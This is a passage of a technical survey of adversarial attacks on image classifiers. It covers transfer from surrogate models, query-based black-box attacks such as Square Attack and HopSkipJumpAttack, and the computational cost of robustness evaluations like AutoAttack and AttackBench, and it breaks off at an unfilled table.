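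Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether, among defended models, more robust ones make better surrogates. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as surrogates against the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They concluded that robustness is not a significant factor. With only ten surrogates, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the result rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

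This finding is compatible with the advantage that Awad and colleagues report, because they compared models with and without adversarial training, while the correlation test compared defended models with each other and only on defended targets. Adversarial training might change which features a network uses, and further gains in robustness might then make little difference to transfer. Awad and colleagues found some support for this when they mapped which pixels influenced each network's answer. An adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Different adversarially trained networks may depend on the same parts of an object and so share weaknesses there.

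Attacks can transfer poorly even between models with the same architecture. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and the reverse attack succeeded on 5.6%. PGD with access to the adversarially trained model's own gradients fooled it on 32.2% of the same images, so a low transfer rate may mean only that the attacker picked an unsuitable surrogate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that the kind of similarity that matters also depends on the attack. For one attack, sharing an underlying architecture helped most, while for a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, shared pretraining and training data mattered more.

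## What changes when the attacker can also query the target?

An attacker who submits only one image cannot tell beforehand whether the surrogate was well chosen. With many queries, the attacker can use the target's outputs to correct a poor surrogate or do without one. But the service may charge for queries, limit how many a user can send, or detect a long run of nearly identical images, so researchers compare these attacks mainly by the number of queries they need.

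### Scores or labels

Some targets return a score for every class, and others return only the predicted label. With scores, the attacker can tell whether a change moved the image closer to the decision boundary, even if the label stayed the same. If the target returns all its softmax probabilities, the attacker can also recover the logit margin, because the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. An attacker who sees only the label learns just which side of the boundary the image is on.

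Attacks that use scores are generally stronger than attacks that use labels alone, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, found that with 10,000 queries the best attack using full scores succeeded almost every time, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes, which gives an attacker more information than a label but less than full scores.

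### Estimating a gradient from scores

With scores, the attacker can estimate the input gradient by finite differences. For component i of the image,

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small number and eᵢ is 1 at component i and 0 elsewhere.

The hidden three-pixel target from the transfer example has a margin of 1.35 − 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃. At the image (0.50, 0.40, 0.90), raising the first pixel by 0.01 gives a margin of 0.18 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.22, so the slope is −0.04/0.02 = −2. Four more queries give the other two slopes, −1.5 and 0.5. The attacker now knows to lower the third pixel, a direction the surrogate got wrong.

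Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per component, or 2d in total. For the 150,528 components of a 224 by 224 colour image, a single gradient takes 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD would take about three million. Using L(x) in place of the second query for each component roughly halves the number of queries but makes the estimate less accurate.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated that attacking a network with slightly larger images would take 536,406 queries per gradient. Instead of computing whole gradients, their attack updates a small batch of components at a time, favours the important ones, and searches fewer dimensions. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, still gave its average on ImageNet as over two million queries.

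Later attacks measure the slope along N random directions u₁ to u_N instead of along every component, and average the results:

ĝ = (1/N) · [s₁u₁ + … + s_N u_N], where sᵢ = [L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x)] / h.

Estimating the gradient from N random directions takes N + 1 queries. When N is much smaller than d, the number of input values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(N/d). For 100 directions and a 224 by 224 colour image, the cosine is about 0.026, so the attacker gets about 2.6% of the white-box gain, ten times the gain from a single random direction.

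### Square Attack

Random search dispenses with gradients altogether. The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the score improves, and otherwise discards it. How well this works depends on what kind of change the attacker tries. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, change one square patch at a time. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
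2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the perturbation throughout the square to +ε or to −ε at random.
3. Clip the pixels and query the target. Keep the change if the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival has fallen.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

On a 224 by 224 image with a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels across to 3. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks apply small square filters, and a square patch covers more whole filters than any other shape of the same area. On ResNet-50, the attack took 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, and 73 when it changed the same number of pixels in squares with one sign per colour channel.

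These are the results of untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or just under 13/255:

| Target | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

For VGG-16, the stripes alone caused a misclassification on at least half the images. A complete attack therefore usually takes far fewer queries than estimating a single gradient by finite differences. However, these were ordinary networks, and any wrong label counted as a success.

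Square Attack can also succeed where a model's gradients are misleading, which is why it is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. For example, on a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 100 restarts of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 left robust accuracy at 36.0%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced it to 2.4% with a single run of Square Attack.

### Finding the boundary from labels alone

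When the target returns only a label, without scores, most small changes to an image leave the output unchanged. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original. Near the decision boundary, small changes can change the label, so the attacker learns from the answers.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, repeat three steps:

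1. Search along the line between the misclassified image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Query B random points very close to that image. Average their directions, counting each as +1 if the target's label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average approximates the direction in which the margin falls fastest.
3. Take a step in that direction, away from the boundary. If the new image is no longer misclassified, halve the step until it is.

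B starts at 100 and grows over the run. An earlier method, Boundary Attack, takes random steps towards the original image and discards any that restore the correct label. HopSkipJumpAttack learns from those answers too. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations on an ImageNet ResNet-50:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
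| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The ℓ∞ version gives a rough idea of how many more queries an attack needs without scores. After 1,000 queries, its median perturbation on ResNet-50 was 0.057. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of only 11 queries with a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.05. The two tests used different images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

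### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

The oldest use of queries is to build a surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only labels and has no large training set. The attacker collects a few images, such as ten of each digit, asks the target to label them, and trains a surrogate on the answers. For each image x, the attacker then creates a new one,

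x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)),

where F is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave x, and λ sets the size of the step. The target labels the new images and the attacker retrains the surrogate. These images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes, so their labels help to locate the target's boundaries. Images of random noise did not work.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models they trained through three commercial services. The models misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples at MetaMind, 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google.

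Each round doubles the number of labelled images, so n starting images require n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. A hundred images would need 6,400 queries after six rounds and 51,200 after nine. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits this growth by adding only κ new images per round after the first σ rounds, for a total of n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, nine rounds would take 3,200 queries for the same hundred starting images. After these queries, the attacker can attack any number of images without querying the target again.

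This approach has not scaled well. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* says it has limited effectiveness against complex targets, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists its need for surrogate training data that closely resembles the target's as a drawback. Newer methods can copy a model without real training data, but *SoK* cites one that needs at least four million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier.

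### Starting from a failed transfer

An attacker who has a surrogate can use it to save queries on each image. In a hybrid attack, the attacker first makes an adversarial example on the surrogate and submits it to the target. If it doesn't fool the target, the attacker starts a query attack from that image instead of the original, because the failed image is often already close to the target's decision boundary.

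Suya, Chi and colleagues started the query attack from adversarial images made on surrogate models. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this reduced the average number of queries against ordinary networks by more than 75%. On ImageNet, where the attacks aimed for a chosen label, transfer alone succeeded on 3.4% of images and the hybrid attack on nearly all of them. They also retrained the surrogates on labels collected during the query attack, but this did not generally help.

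### The surrogate's gradient as a hint

The surrogate can also make gradient estimation cheaper. Prior-guided random gradient-free methods, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2019, replace each random direction uᵢ with a mixture

wᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ.

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, rᵢ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the surrogate gets. The attacker queries the target to measure the slope along each mixture, so a poor surrogate wastes queries but doesn't determine the result.

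On large images, a surrogate's gradient can help even when its cosine with the target's gradient is small, as it does in transfer. Suya, Chi and colleagues doubted that such hints could help, because they found the two gradients to be almost perpendicular. But by the √(N/d) rule, a surrogate direction with a cosine of 0.1 is as good as an estimate from about 1,500 random directions on a 224 by 224 photograph, though only about eight on a handwritten digit with 784 pixels.

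*SoK* compared plain Square Attack with two attacks that use the same four surrogates in different ways. ODS-RGF takes its search directions from the surrogates' gradients. Hybrid-Square first tries adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then runs Square Attack on the images where transfer fails.

| Attack | Use of surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
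| ODS-RGF | search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | transfer first | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates to choose search directions, took 46% fewer queries than Square Attack, and trying a transfer attack first took 95% fewer. The 46% reduction can't be attributed to the surrogates alone, because ODS-RGF and Square Attack also search in different ways.

More recent attacks learn from surrogates less directly. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes one such attack, DifAttack, which trains a network to separate an image's adversarial features from its visible content, then uses queries to adjust only the adversarial features. Many of these methods still depend on transferability or extra training.

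### Contract And Conquer

None of the attacks so far comes with a guarantee of success. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, published in March, prove that under certain assumptions their attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. It trains a new surrogate for each image it attacks:

1. Query the target on the original image x and on the real images closest to it, 300 in all, and train a small surrogate to reproduce the answers (distillation).
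2. Run a white-box attack on the surrogate within the ℓ∞ budget ε to get a candidate z₁, and submit it to the target.
3. If the target gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, stop. Otherwise, add z₁ and the target's answer to the training set and retrain the surrogate.
4. Shrink the search region. The next candidate must be within the budget and also closer to z₁ than z₁ was to x, by a factor t slightly below 1. Repeat from step 2, with each new candidate closer to the last by at least the same factor.

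The proof relies on the candidates getting closer together, with the last two at most t^(j−1) · ε apart after j rounds. Suppose that on every training image the surrogate's top probability exceeds the next by more than 2c, and that moving a distance r changes no probability by more than γr. Once two successive candidates are less than c/γ apart, the surrogate must give them the same label. It learned the earlier candidate's label from the target, and its label for the later one is wrong because the white-box attack succeeded. The target therefore misclassified the earlier candidate. This takes at most roughly ln(γε/c) / ln(1/t) rounds.

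The proof needs three assumptions:

- the surrogate reproduces every answer the target has given, with the required confidence;
- one bound γ holds for the surrogates from all the rounds;
- the white-box attack finds an adversarial example for the surrogate in every round, even as the search region shrinks.

Chistyakova and Pautov argue that a suitable architecture and training can satisfy the first and third assumptions together, and that both can be checked in practice. But the third assumption cannot hold indefinitely if the target is robust at x. The target would label every candidate correctly, and eventually the small remaining region would contain no adversarial example for the surrogate. The guarantee therefore cannot be used to show in advance that a particular target has an adversarial example.

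The bound is also loose at the settings used in the experiments, where t was 0.99 and ε was 32/255. The attack is limited to 500 queries and uses 300 for its first labels, so it can run at most 200 rounds, which shrink the maximum distance between candidates to about 13% of ε. If the surrogate's label can change within 1/255 of a training image, as can happen with ordinary networks, the bound is more than 340 rounds. Local distillation therefore probably explains more of the attack's measured success than the guarantee does.

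The attack fooled ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on all 100 ImageNet images tested, whether it used scores or only labels, with an average of 488 to 490 queries. These averages are close to the limit because, after a success, the attack restarts with a smaller budget to look for a closer adversarial example, so they don't measure how soon it first succeeded. With labels alone, its average ℓ∞ perturbation on ResNet-50 was 15% smaller than that of the best competitor, GeoDA, and 58% smaller than HopSkipJumpAttack's.

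The comparison with Square Attack is less informative. Square Attack fooled the vision transformer on only 26% of images within 500 queries, which is a clear advantage for the new method. But Square Attack doesn't try to make its perturbations small, so its larger distances are only weak evidence that the new method is better. Chistyakova and Pautov also train a network for 100 epochs in each round for every image, and query counts don't include that computation.

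### Unequal assumptions and unequal images

According to *SoK*, papers often compare attacks that assume different things about the attacker. For example, ODS-RGF beat Square Attack in its original evaluation, but it had four surrogates and Square Attack had none. Once Square Attack could use the same surrogates, it needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF.

The survey classifies attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and how much data the attacker has and how closely it resembles the target's training data. Most work on transfer assumes the surrogate was trained on data very similar to the target's. Someone attacking a private service is more likely to have plenty of loosely related data, and the survey found no attack designed for that case. It found only one attack designed for targets that return just the top few scores. The survey's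 adaptation of Square Attack improved on that attack, but one that used only the label mostly did better still.

Transfer studies often stop every attack after a fixed number of steps, as the 2026 benchmark did, and an arbitrary limit can also distort comparisons. In one targeted test, running an attack called MIDI-FGSM for longer raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still finished sooner than a rival did with the usual 40 steps. Success on the surrogate is a poor signal for when to stop, because it reached 100% almost immediately while success on the target was still rising.

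Average results also hide large differences between images. In one of the survey's tests, Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, which is random noise chosen without feedback from the target. Such images raise every attack's success rate and are little help in comparing attacks. The survey recommends harder tests, with chosen labels, smaller budgets and adversarially trained targets.

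When researchers average queries over successful attacks only, an attack that fails on hard images can seem to need fewer queries than one that succeeds on them. In an ℓ2 test on Inception v3 by Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where all the attacks in the test succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

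An attacker who doesn't care which images the attack works on can use these differences by trying the most promising images first. To get ten adversarial examples from a pool of 100 ImageNet photographs, Suya, Chi and colleagues used over 70% fewer queries this way than by attacking the photographs in random order.

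## How much computation do these attacks take?

An attacker who has the weights of the target or of a surrogate pays in computation instead of queries. Nearly all of the work is running images through the network, forwards for the output and backwards for the gradient. Counting these model passes gives a cost that doesn't depend on the computer. For a gradient attack,

cost = images × restarts × target classes × steps × (forward pass + backward pass).

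An untargeted attack counts as one target class, and a single run counts as one restart.

### A worked example

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports that one forward pass of ResNet-50 on a 224 by 224 photograph takes about 3.8 billion multiply-and-add operations. A backward pass that computes only the input gradient takes roughly as many, so one attack step takes about 7.6 billion. In training, the backward pass also computes the gradient for the weights, which about doubles the computation in that pass. Attack code that also computes the weight gradient wastes around a third of its computation.

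The table applies the formula to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with one run per target class. The last column assumes a graphics processor (GPU) that sustains ten trillion of these operations per second.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Passes per image | Total passes | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 2 | 10,000 | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 4 seconds |
| 100 steps, untargeted | 200 | 1 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6 minutes |
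| 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes | 1,800 | 9 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 57 minutes |
| 100 steps for each of 999 wrong classes | 199,800 | 999 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4 days |

These factors multiply, so five restarts of the nine-class attack would take nearly five hours. If each pass through the network took ten times as long, all the times in the table would be ten times as long, but the pass counts would stay the same.

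### Memory, batches and stopping early

A GPU reaches its full speed only when it processes many images together, in a batch. Batching shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the number of passes per image. Memory limits the batch size, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer for every image in the batch. Cinà and colleagues used batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images or 32 ImageNet images on GPUs with 16 GB of memory. Scionis and colleagues had 94 GB and could fit 500 CIFAR-10 images for most models and 100 to 250 ImageNet images. Running an attack for more steps takes more time but no more memory, since the program can discard each step's intermediate results before starting the next.

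If only robust accuracy at a fixed ε matters, the attack can stop on each image as soon as it finds an adversarial example. Suppose a 100-step attack succeeds on half the images after ten steps on average and never succeeds on the rest. The average image then needs 55 steps instead of 100. The program has to remove finished images from the batch to reduce computation, or the GPU will keep processing them. Images on which the attack fails always take all 100 steps, so robust models require the most computation to test. A minimum-norm attack can't stop at its first success, because it still has to search for a smaller perturbation.

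### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, is the usual standard for measuring robust accuracy at a fixed budget, and RobustBench uses it to rank models. It runs the four attacks in order, giving each one only the images that survived the earlier ones. The table gives the default settings in the released code for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and the maximum number of passes each attack can make on one image.

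| Part | Runs | Steps per run | Passes per step | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | 9 | 100 | 2 | 1,800 |
| FAB, aimed at chosen wrong classes | 9 | 100 | 3 | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Total | | | | 9,700 |

FAB needs a third pass at each step because the code runs the new image forward again to check its label. The total excludes a few passes for starting each run and checking the results. For the 5,000 photographs in the ResNet-50 example, the maximum is 48.5 million passes, which would take about five hours.

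Few models reach that ceiling on average, because many images drop out along the way. If a₀ is clean accuracy and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the accuracies left after the first three attacks, the average number of passes per image is about

200a₀ + 1,800a₁ + 2,700a₂ + 5,000a₃.

That is about 5,080 for a model whose accuracy is 90% on clean images, 54% after the first attack, and 51% after both the second and the third.

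Scionis and colleagues measured the actual number of passes per image on 30 defended models under three norms. The average ranged from 183, on a model with a robust accuracy of zero, to 7,566, on one with 77.1%. Two CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ robust accuracies of about 51% averaged 5,073 and 5,074 passes, almost exactly what the formula gives. The average rises almost linearly with robust accuracy, by about 96 passes per percentage point. Extending the line to 100% gives around 9,750 passes for an image that survives all four attacks, close to the ceiling in the table.

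Xie and colleagues say that AutoAttack needs 4,900 "attack steps", but they don't explain what they count as a step. The default settings allow 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 steps of Square Attack, and 4,900 matches neither number nor their sum. The figure of 7,566 is an average over images, counts forward and backward passes separately, and depends on the model. The 4,900 and 7,566 figures aren't interchangeable, and neither is the most computation that AutoAttack can use on one image.

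### What does AttackBench compare?

Papers that introduce a new attack have often compared it with older ones by giving each the same number of steps. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench (AAAI 2025) to compare attacks on the same models with the same limit on computation. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. The paper reports 815 experiments, but its breakdown (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) adds up to 650.

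AttackBench counts the forward and backward passes made through the model and stops the attack after 2,000 per image, which is 1,000 steps for an ordinary gradient attack. It then takes the best adversarial example the attack found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one. For fixed-budget attacks, it tries different values of ε to find the smallest one that works, and all of these runs count toward the same 2,000 passes.

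The optimality score measures how close an attack's robustness curve is to the best curve that all the attacks together can produce. Let A be the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the best curve, ρ the clean accuracy, and ε₀ the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. The score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. AttackBench averages each attack's scores over models.

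The earlier example with five images shows how the score works. Attack A found perturbations of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 (in units of 1/255), and attack B found 0, 3, 4, 10 and 14. The area under a curve equals the average distance, which is 6.0 for A, 6.2 for B and 5.8 when the smaller of the two distances is used for each image. With ρ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 14, A scores 5.2/5.4, or 96%, and B scores 93%. If the comparison also included a perfect attack, which found the true minimums of 0, 2, 4, 7 and 13, A's score would fall to 88% even though A's results were the same. A high score therefore means that an attack did well compared with the other attacks tested, which may all have missed the same perturbations.

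These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm:

| Attack | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 62.9% | 40 | 20 | 7.9 s |
| PGD | 93.2% | 1,000 | 990 | 281.8 s |
| APGD | 97.5% | 775 | 755 | 711.5 s |
| APGD, targeted | 97.6% | 629 | 584 | 626.1 s |

The one-step attack uses 60 passes instead of two because the outer search runs it at about twenty budgets. Targeted APGD, the best ℓ∞ attack, took 79 times as long and raised the score by almost 35 points. Plain PGD got within 4.4 points of targeted APGD's score in under half the time.

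The table also shows that APGD made fewer passes than PGD but took two and a half times as long, so the number of passes is an imperfect guide to running time. Cinà and colleagues attribute similar slowness under the ℓ1 norm to APGD's original code and to the outer search. Of the libraries they tested, only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own ε, which such a search needs to process many images together. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD made 1,990 passes in 334 seconds, about as fast as other attacks.

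Some attacks score about as high as the best attack in much less time. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN matched APGD's score of 92.9% in 278 seconds instead of 709. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, PDPGD scored 97.3% and APGD 98%, but APGD took three times as long. The fastest ℓ0 attack, VFGA, saves many passes by stopping early. It scored 80.2% on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it found an adversarial perturbation of any size for only 63.6% of images.

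### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starts, which was 1 in the original and 5 in ART. Each start runs for 100 steps and uses 200 passes, so the limit of 2,000 passes allows ten values of ε with one start but only two with five. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but ART's version scored lower because it ran out of passes before it could try small values of ε.

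Other versions waste passes within each step. Some implementations of FAB and of the Carlini and Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, although subtracting the logits first gives the same answer with one backward pass instead of two. EAD, an ℓ1 attack related to Carlini and Wagner's, made 923 forward and 923 backward passes in the library Foolbox. In ART it made 334 forward and 1,665 backward passes, nearly reaching the limit after about a third as many steps. It scored 70% in Foolbox and 53.3% in ART. DeepFool under ℓ2 took 21 seconds in Foolbox and 318 in ART, where it also scored lower.

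A different default loss can have an even larger effect. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 39.1% in its original code, which used cross-entropy, and 97% in AdvLib, which uses DLR by default. Cinà and colleagues also found bugs. One attack's original code crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during projection.

The limit of 2,000 passes per image favours attacks that get good results quickly. Most versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack use 10,000 steps by default, spread over repeated runs to find the penalty weight c, and the researchers had to shorten the attack to fit. The worst ℓ∞ version scored 62.5%, slightly below the one-step attack, and took 2,314 seconds. That is a fair result for an attacker limited to 2,000 passes, but it doesn't show how strong the attack would be at full length.

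### Cheaper evaluations

No attack in AttackBench reached a score of 100%, which is a reason to combine attacks, but each added attack increases the computation required. Several recently proposed methods are meant to match, or nearly match, AutoAttack's accuracy with less computation.

The Probability Margin Attack of Xie and colleagues is a single run of 100 steps, or about 200 passes. On one ImageNet model, Swin-B, it took 718 seconds, about 3% of the 22,328 seconds AutoAttack took. Based on pass counts alone, the figure would be closer to 11%, because only 16.5% of the images survived AutoAttack and the rest dropped out early. Some of the saving must therefore have another source, perhaps less overhead per pass.

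AutoAttack found more adversarial examples than the shorter attack on 26 of the 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested, but the two measurements never differed by more than 0.37 percentage points. They estimated that AutoAttack would take months on a set of a million images, so the shorter attack was the only practical choice for a set of that size.

Adding targeted APGD makes a two-part attack of at most about 2,000 passes. It took 25% of AutoAttack's time and gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points. It leaves out FAB and Square Attack, which together account for 7,700 of AutoAttack's 9,700 passes. So on these adversarially trained models, AutoAttack spends most of its computation on the parts that are easiest to replace. AutoAttack includes Square Attack mainly for models with misleading gradients. These models don't have that problem, so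 the comparison can't show that Square Attack is unnecessary in general.

Xie and colleagues also tested ten CIFAR-10 models with more and more attacks, up to 17. Compared with AutoAttack, the full set lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.18 points on nine models and by 0.99 points on the tenth, which combines several classifiers. The extra attacks made little difference for most models, but an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which model will be the exception.

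Users of the ensembles that Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026 can choose 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. The researchers started with an empty ensemble and repeatedly made the addition that raised the average optimality score most per extra pass. An addition could be a new attack, a longer run of one already chosen, a restart or a run aimed at a particular wrong class. They chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, where the average scores were within 0.4 points of those on the first group.

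Under ℓ∞, the smallest ensemble uses 800 passes for FMN and 3,200 for the minimum-norm version of APGD with two different losses. Larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so a user can start with 4,000 passes and continue later without repeating them. Increasing the number of passes from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average score on the 13 test models by 1.1 points under ℓ1, 0.7 under ℓ2 and 0.3 under ℓ∞.

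Whether the ensemble takes less computation than AutoAttack depends on the model and on what the evaluator wants to know. On one robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, AutoAttack averaged 6,687 passes and measured robust accuracy at 67.8%, while the 4,000-pass ensemble measured 67.9%. On a weak ImageNet model under ℓ2, AutoAttack needed only 372 passes to reach 2.2%, while the ensemble used its full 4,000 to reach 2.0%. But the ensemble gives a whole robustness curve, whereas AutoAttack must be run separately at each perturbation budget. Running it at the ten budgets Scionis and colleagues used for comparison would take roughly 45,000 passes per image, based on the averages above.

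The smallest ensemble is also sometimes enough to compare two models, because more computation can lower a measured robustness curve but cannot raise it. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is below an established model's curve after 12,000, the new model would still measure as less robust on those images after 12,000, so the evaluator can stop after a third of the passes. Scionis and colleagues give an example from their own collection in which this holds at every budget. The advertised amounts of computation exclude designing the ensembles, which required first running every candidate attack on the reference models.

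A simpler way to save computation is to shorten the standard test. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, had a single consumer GPU and models that had taken a lot of computation to train. He tested CIFAR models on a quarter of the test images, reduced the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB. His robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's.

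Wang attributes the difference to borderline images that would have been misclassified under a longer attack, and a weaker attack does raise measured robust accuracy. But the smaller sample can also shift the result. For a model with a robust accuracy near 70%, a random quarter of the 10,000 test images typically gives a figure about 0.8 points above or below the full result. He argues that the shortcut doesn't affect comparisons because every model was tested on the same images with the same settings. That is reasonable for large differences, but his new defence improved robust accuracy by as little as 0.4 points on one CIFAR-100 model. A defence that only slows an attack down would also look better under a 40-step limit.

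### What does a surrogate attack cost?

A transfer attack may need only one request to the target, but the work on the surrogate follows a formula of its own:

passes per image = steps × gradients per step × surrogates × 2.

The attacker also has to get the surrogates. Ordinary ImageNet networks are free to download, so this often takes no training. If no public model does the target's task, the attacker has to train one, but can then reuse it for every image.

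The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gave every untargeted attack ten steps, regardless of how many gradients the attack computed per step. The table shows how much the computation can differ between attacks, with variance tuning using twenty neighbours as an example.

| Attack | Steps | Gradients per step | Surrogates | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
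| Current point and one look-ahead point (IE-FGSM) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| Momentum on four surrogates | 10 | 1 | 4 | 80 |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 10 | 21 | 1 | 420 |
| Momentum, targeted | 300 | 1 | 1 | 600 |
| Variance tuning, targeted, on four surrogates | 300 | 21 | 4 | 50,400 |

In the benchmark, variance tuning used about 21 times as much computation as momentum, and its average success rate was 14 points higher. IE-FGSM used twice as much computation as momentum, and its rate was 5 points higher. A table of results at "ten steps" does not show these differences in computation. Extra gradients don't always help. PC-I-FGSM first runs an existing attack to predict where the image will end up, then combines that prediction with the current image. It averaged 38.3%, the same as momentum alone. NI-FGSM computes its single gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one and averaged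 40.0% with no extra computation.

Attacks that look for flat maxima have another loop that the step count leaves out. Before each step, RAP searches for the small change to the image that would most weaken the attack. If this search takes eight gradients, ten steps require 180 passes instead of 20. Comparing attacks at equal passes would be fairer than comparing them at equal steps, but someone would still have to decide how an attack that needs fewer passes should use the rest. An attacker could spend 420 passes on 210 momentum steps, on ten steps with 21 surrogates, or on a mixture, and the resulting images may transfer very differently.

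Using more surrogates also takes more memory if the attacker keeps them all loaded. An attacker short of memory can load them one at a time and add up their gradients, which takes the same number of passes but more time.

A generator does most of its computation in training and then needs only one pass per image. Training for one round on ImageNet's 1.28 million images takes at least 2.56 million passes through the surrogate. The generator therefore uses less computation in total than an attack that takes 20 passes per image only after about 128,000 images, or after about 6,100 if the attack takes 420 passes per image.

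Attacks that train a new surrogate for every image take far more computation. Chistyakova and Pautov's method makes at most 500 queries to the target, but it trains its surrogate for 100 rounds over the data each time it gets a new output from the target. With 300 to 500 training images and nearly 200 outputs, attacking one image takes roughly 15 million passes through a small network. The method makes sense for an attacker who has plenty of computing power but can make few queries.

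### PGD inside adversarial training

Adversarial training runs an attack on every training image in every epoch. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image. An attack with K steps adds 2K more passes, for a total of 2K + 2. One-step adversarial training therefore takes 4 passes per image, and ten-step PGD training takes 22, eleven times as many as ordinary training.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed more than twenty methods on the same network, ResNet-18, with the same training schedule. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

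| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
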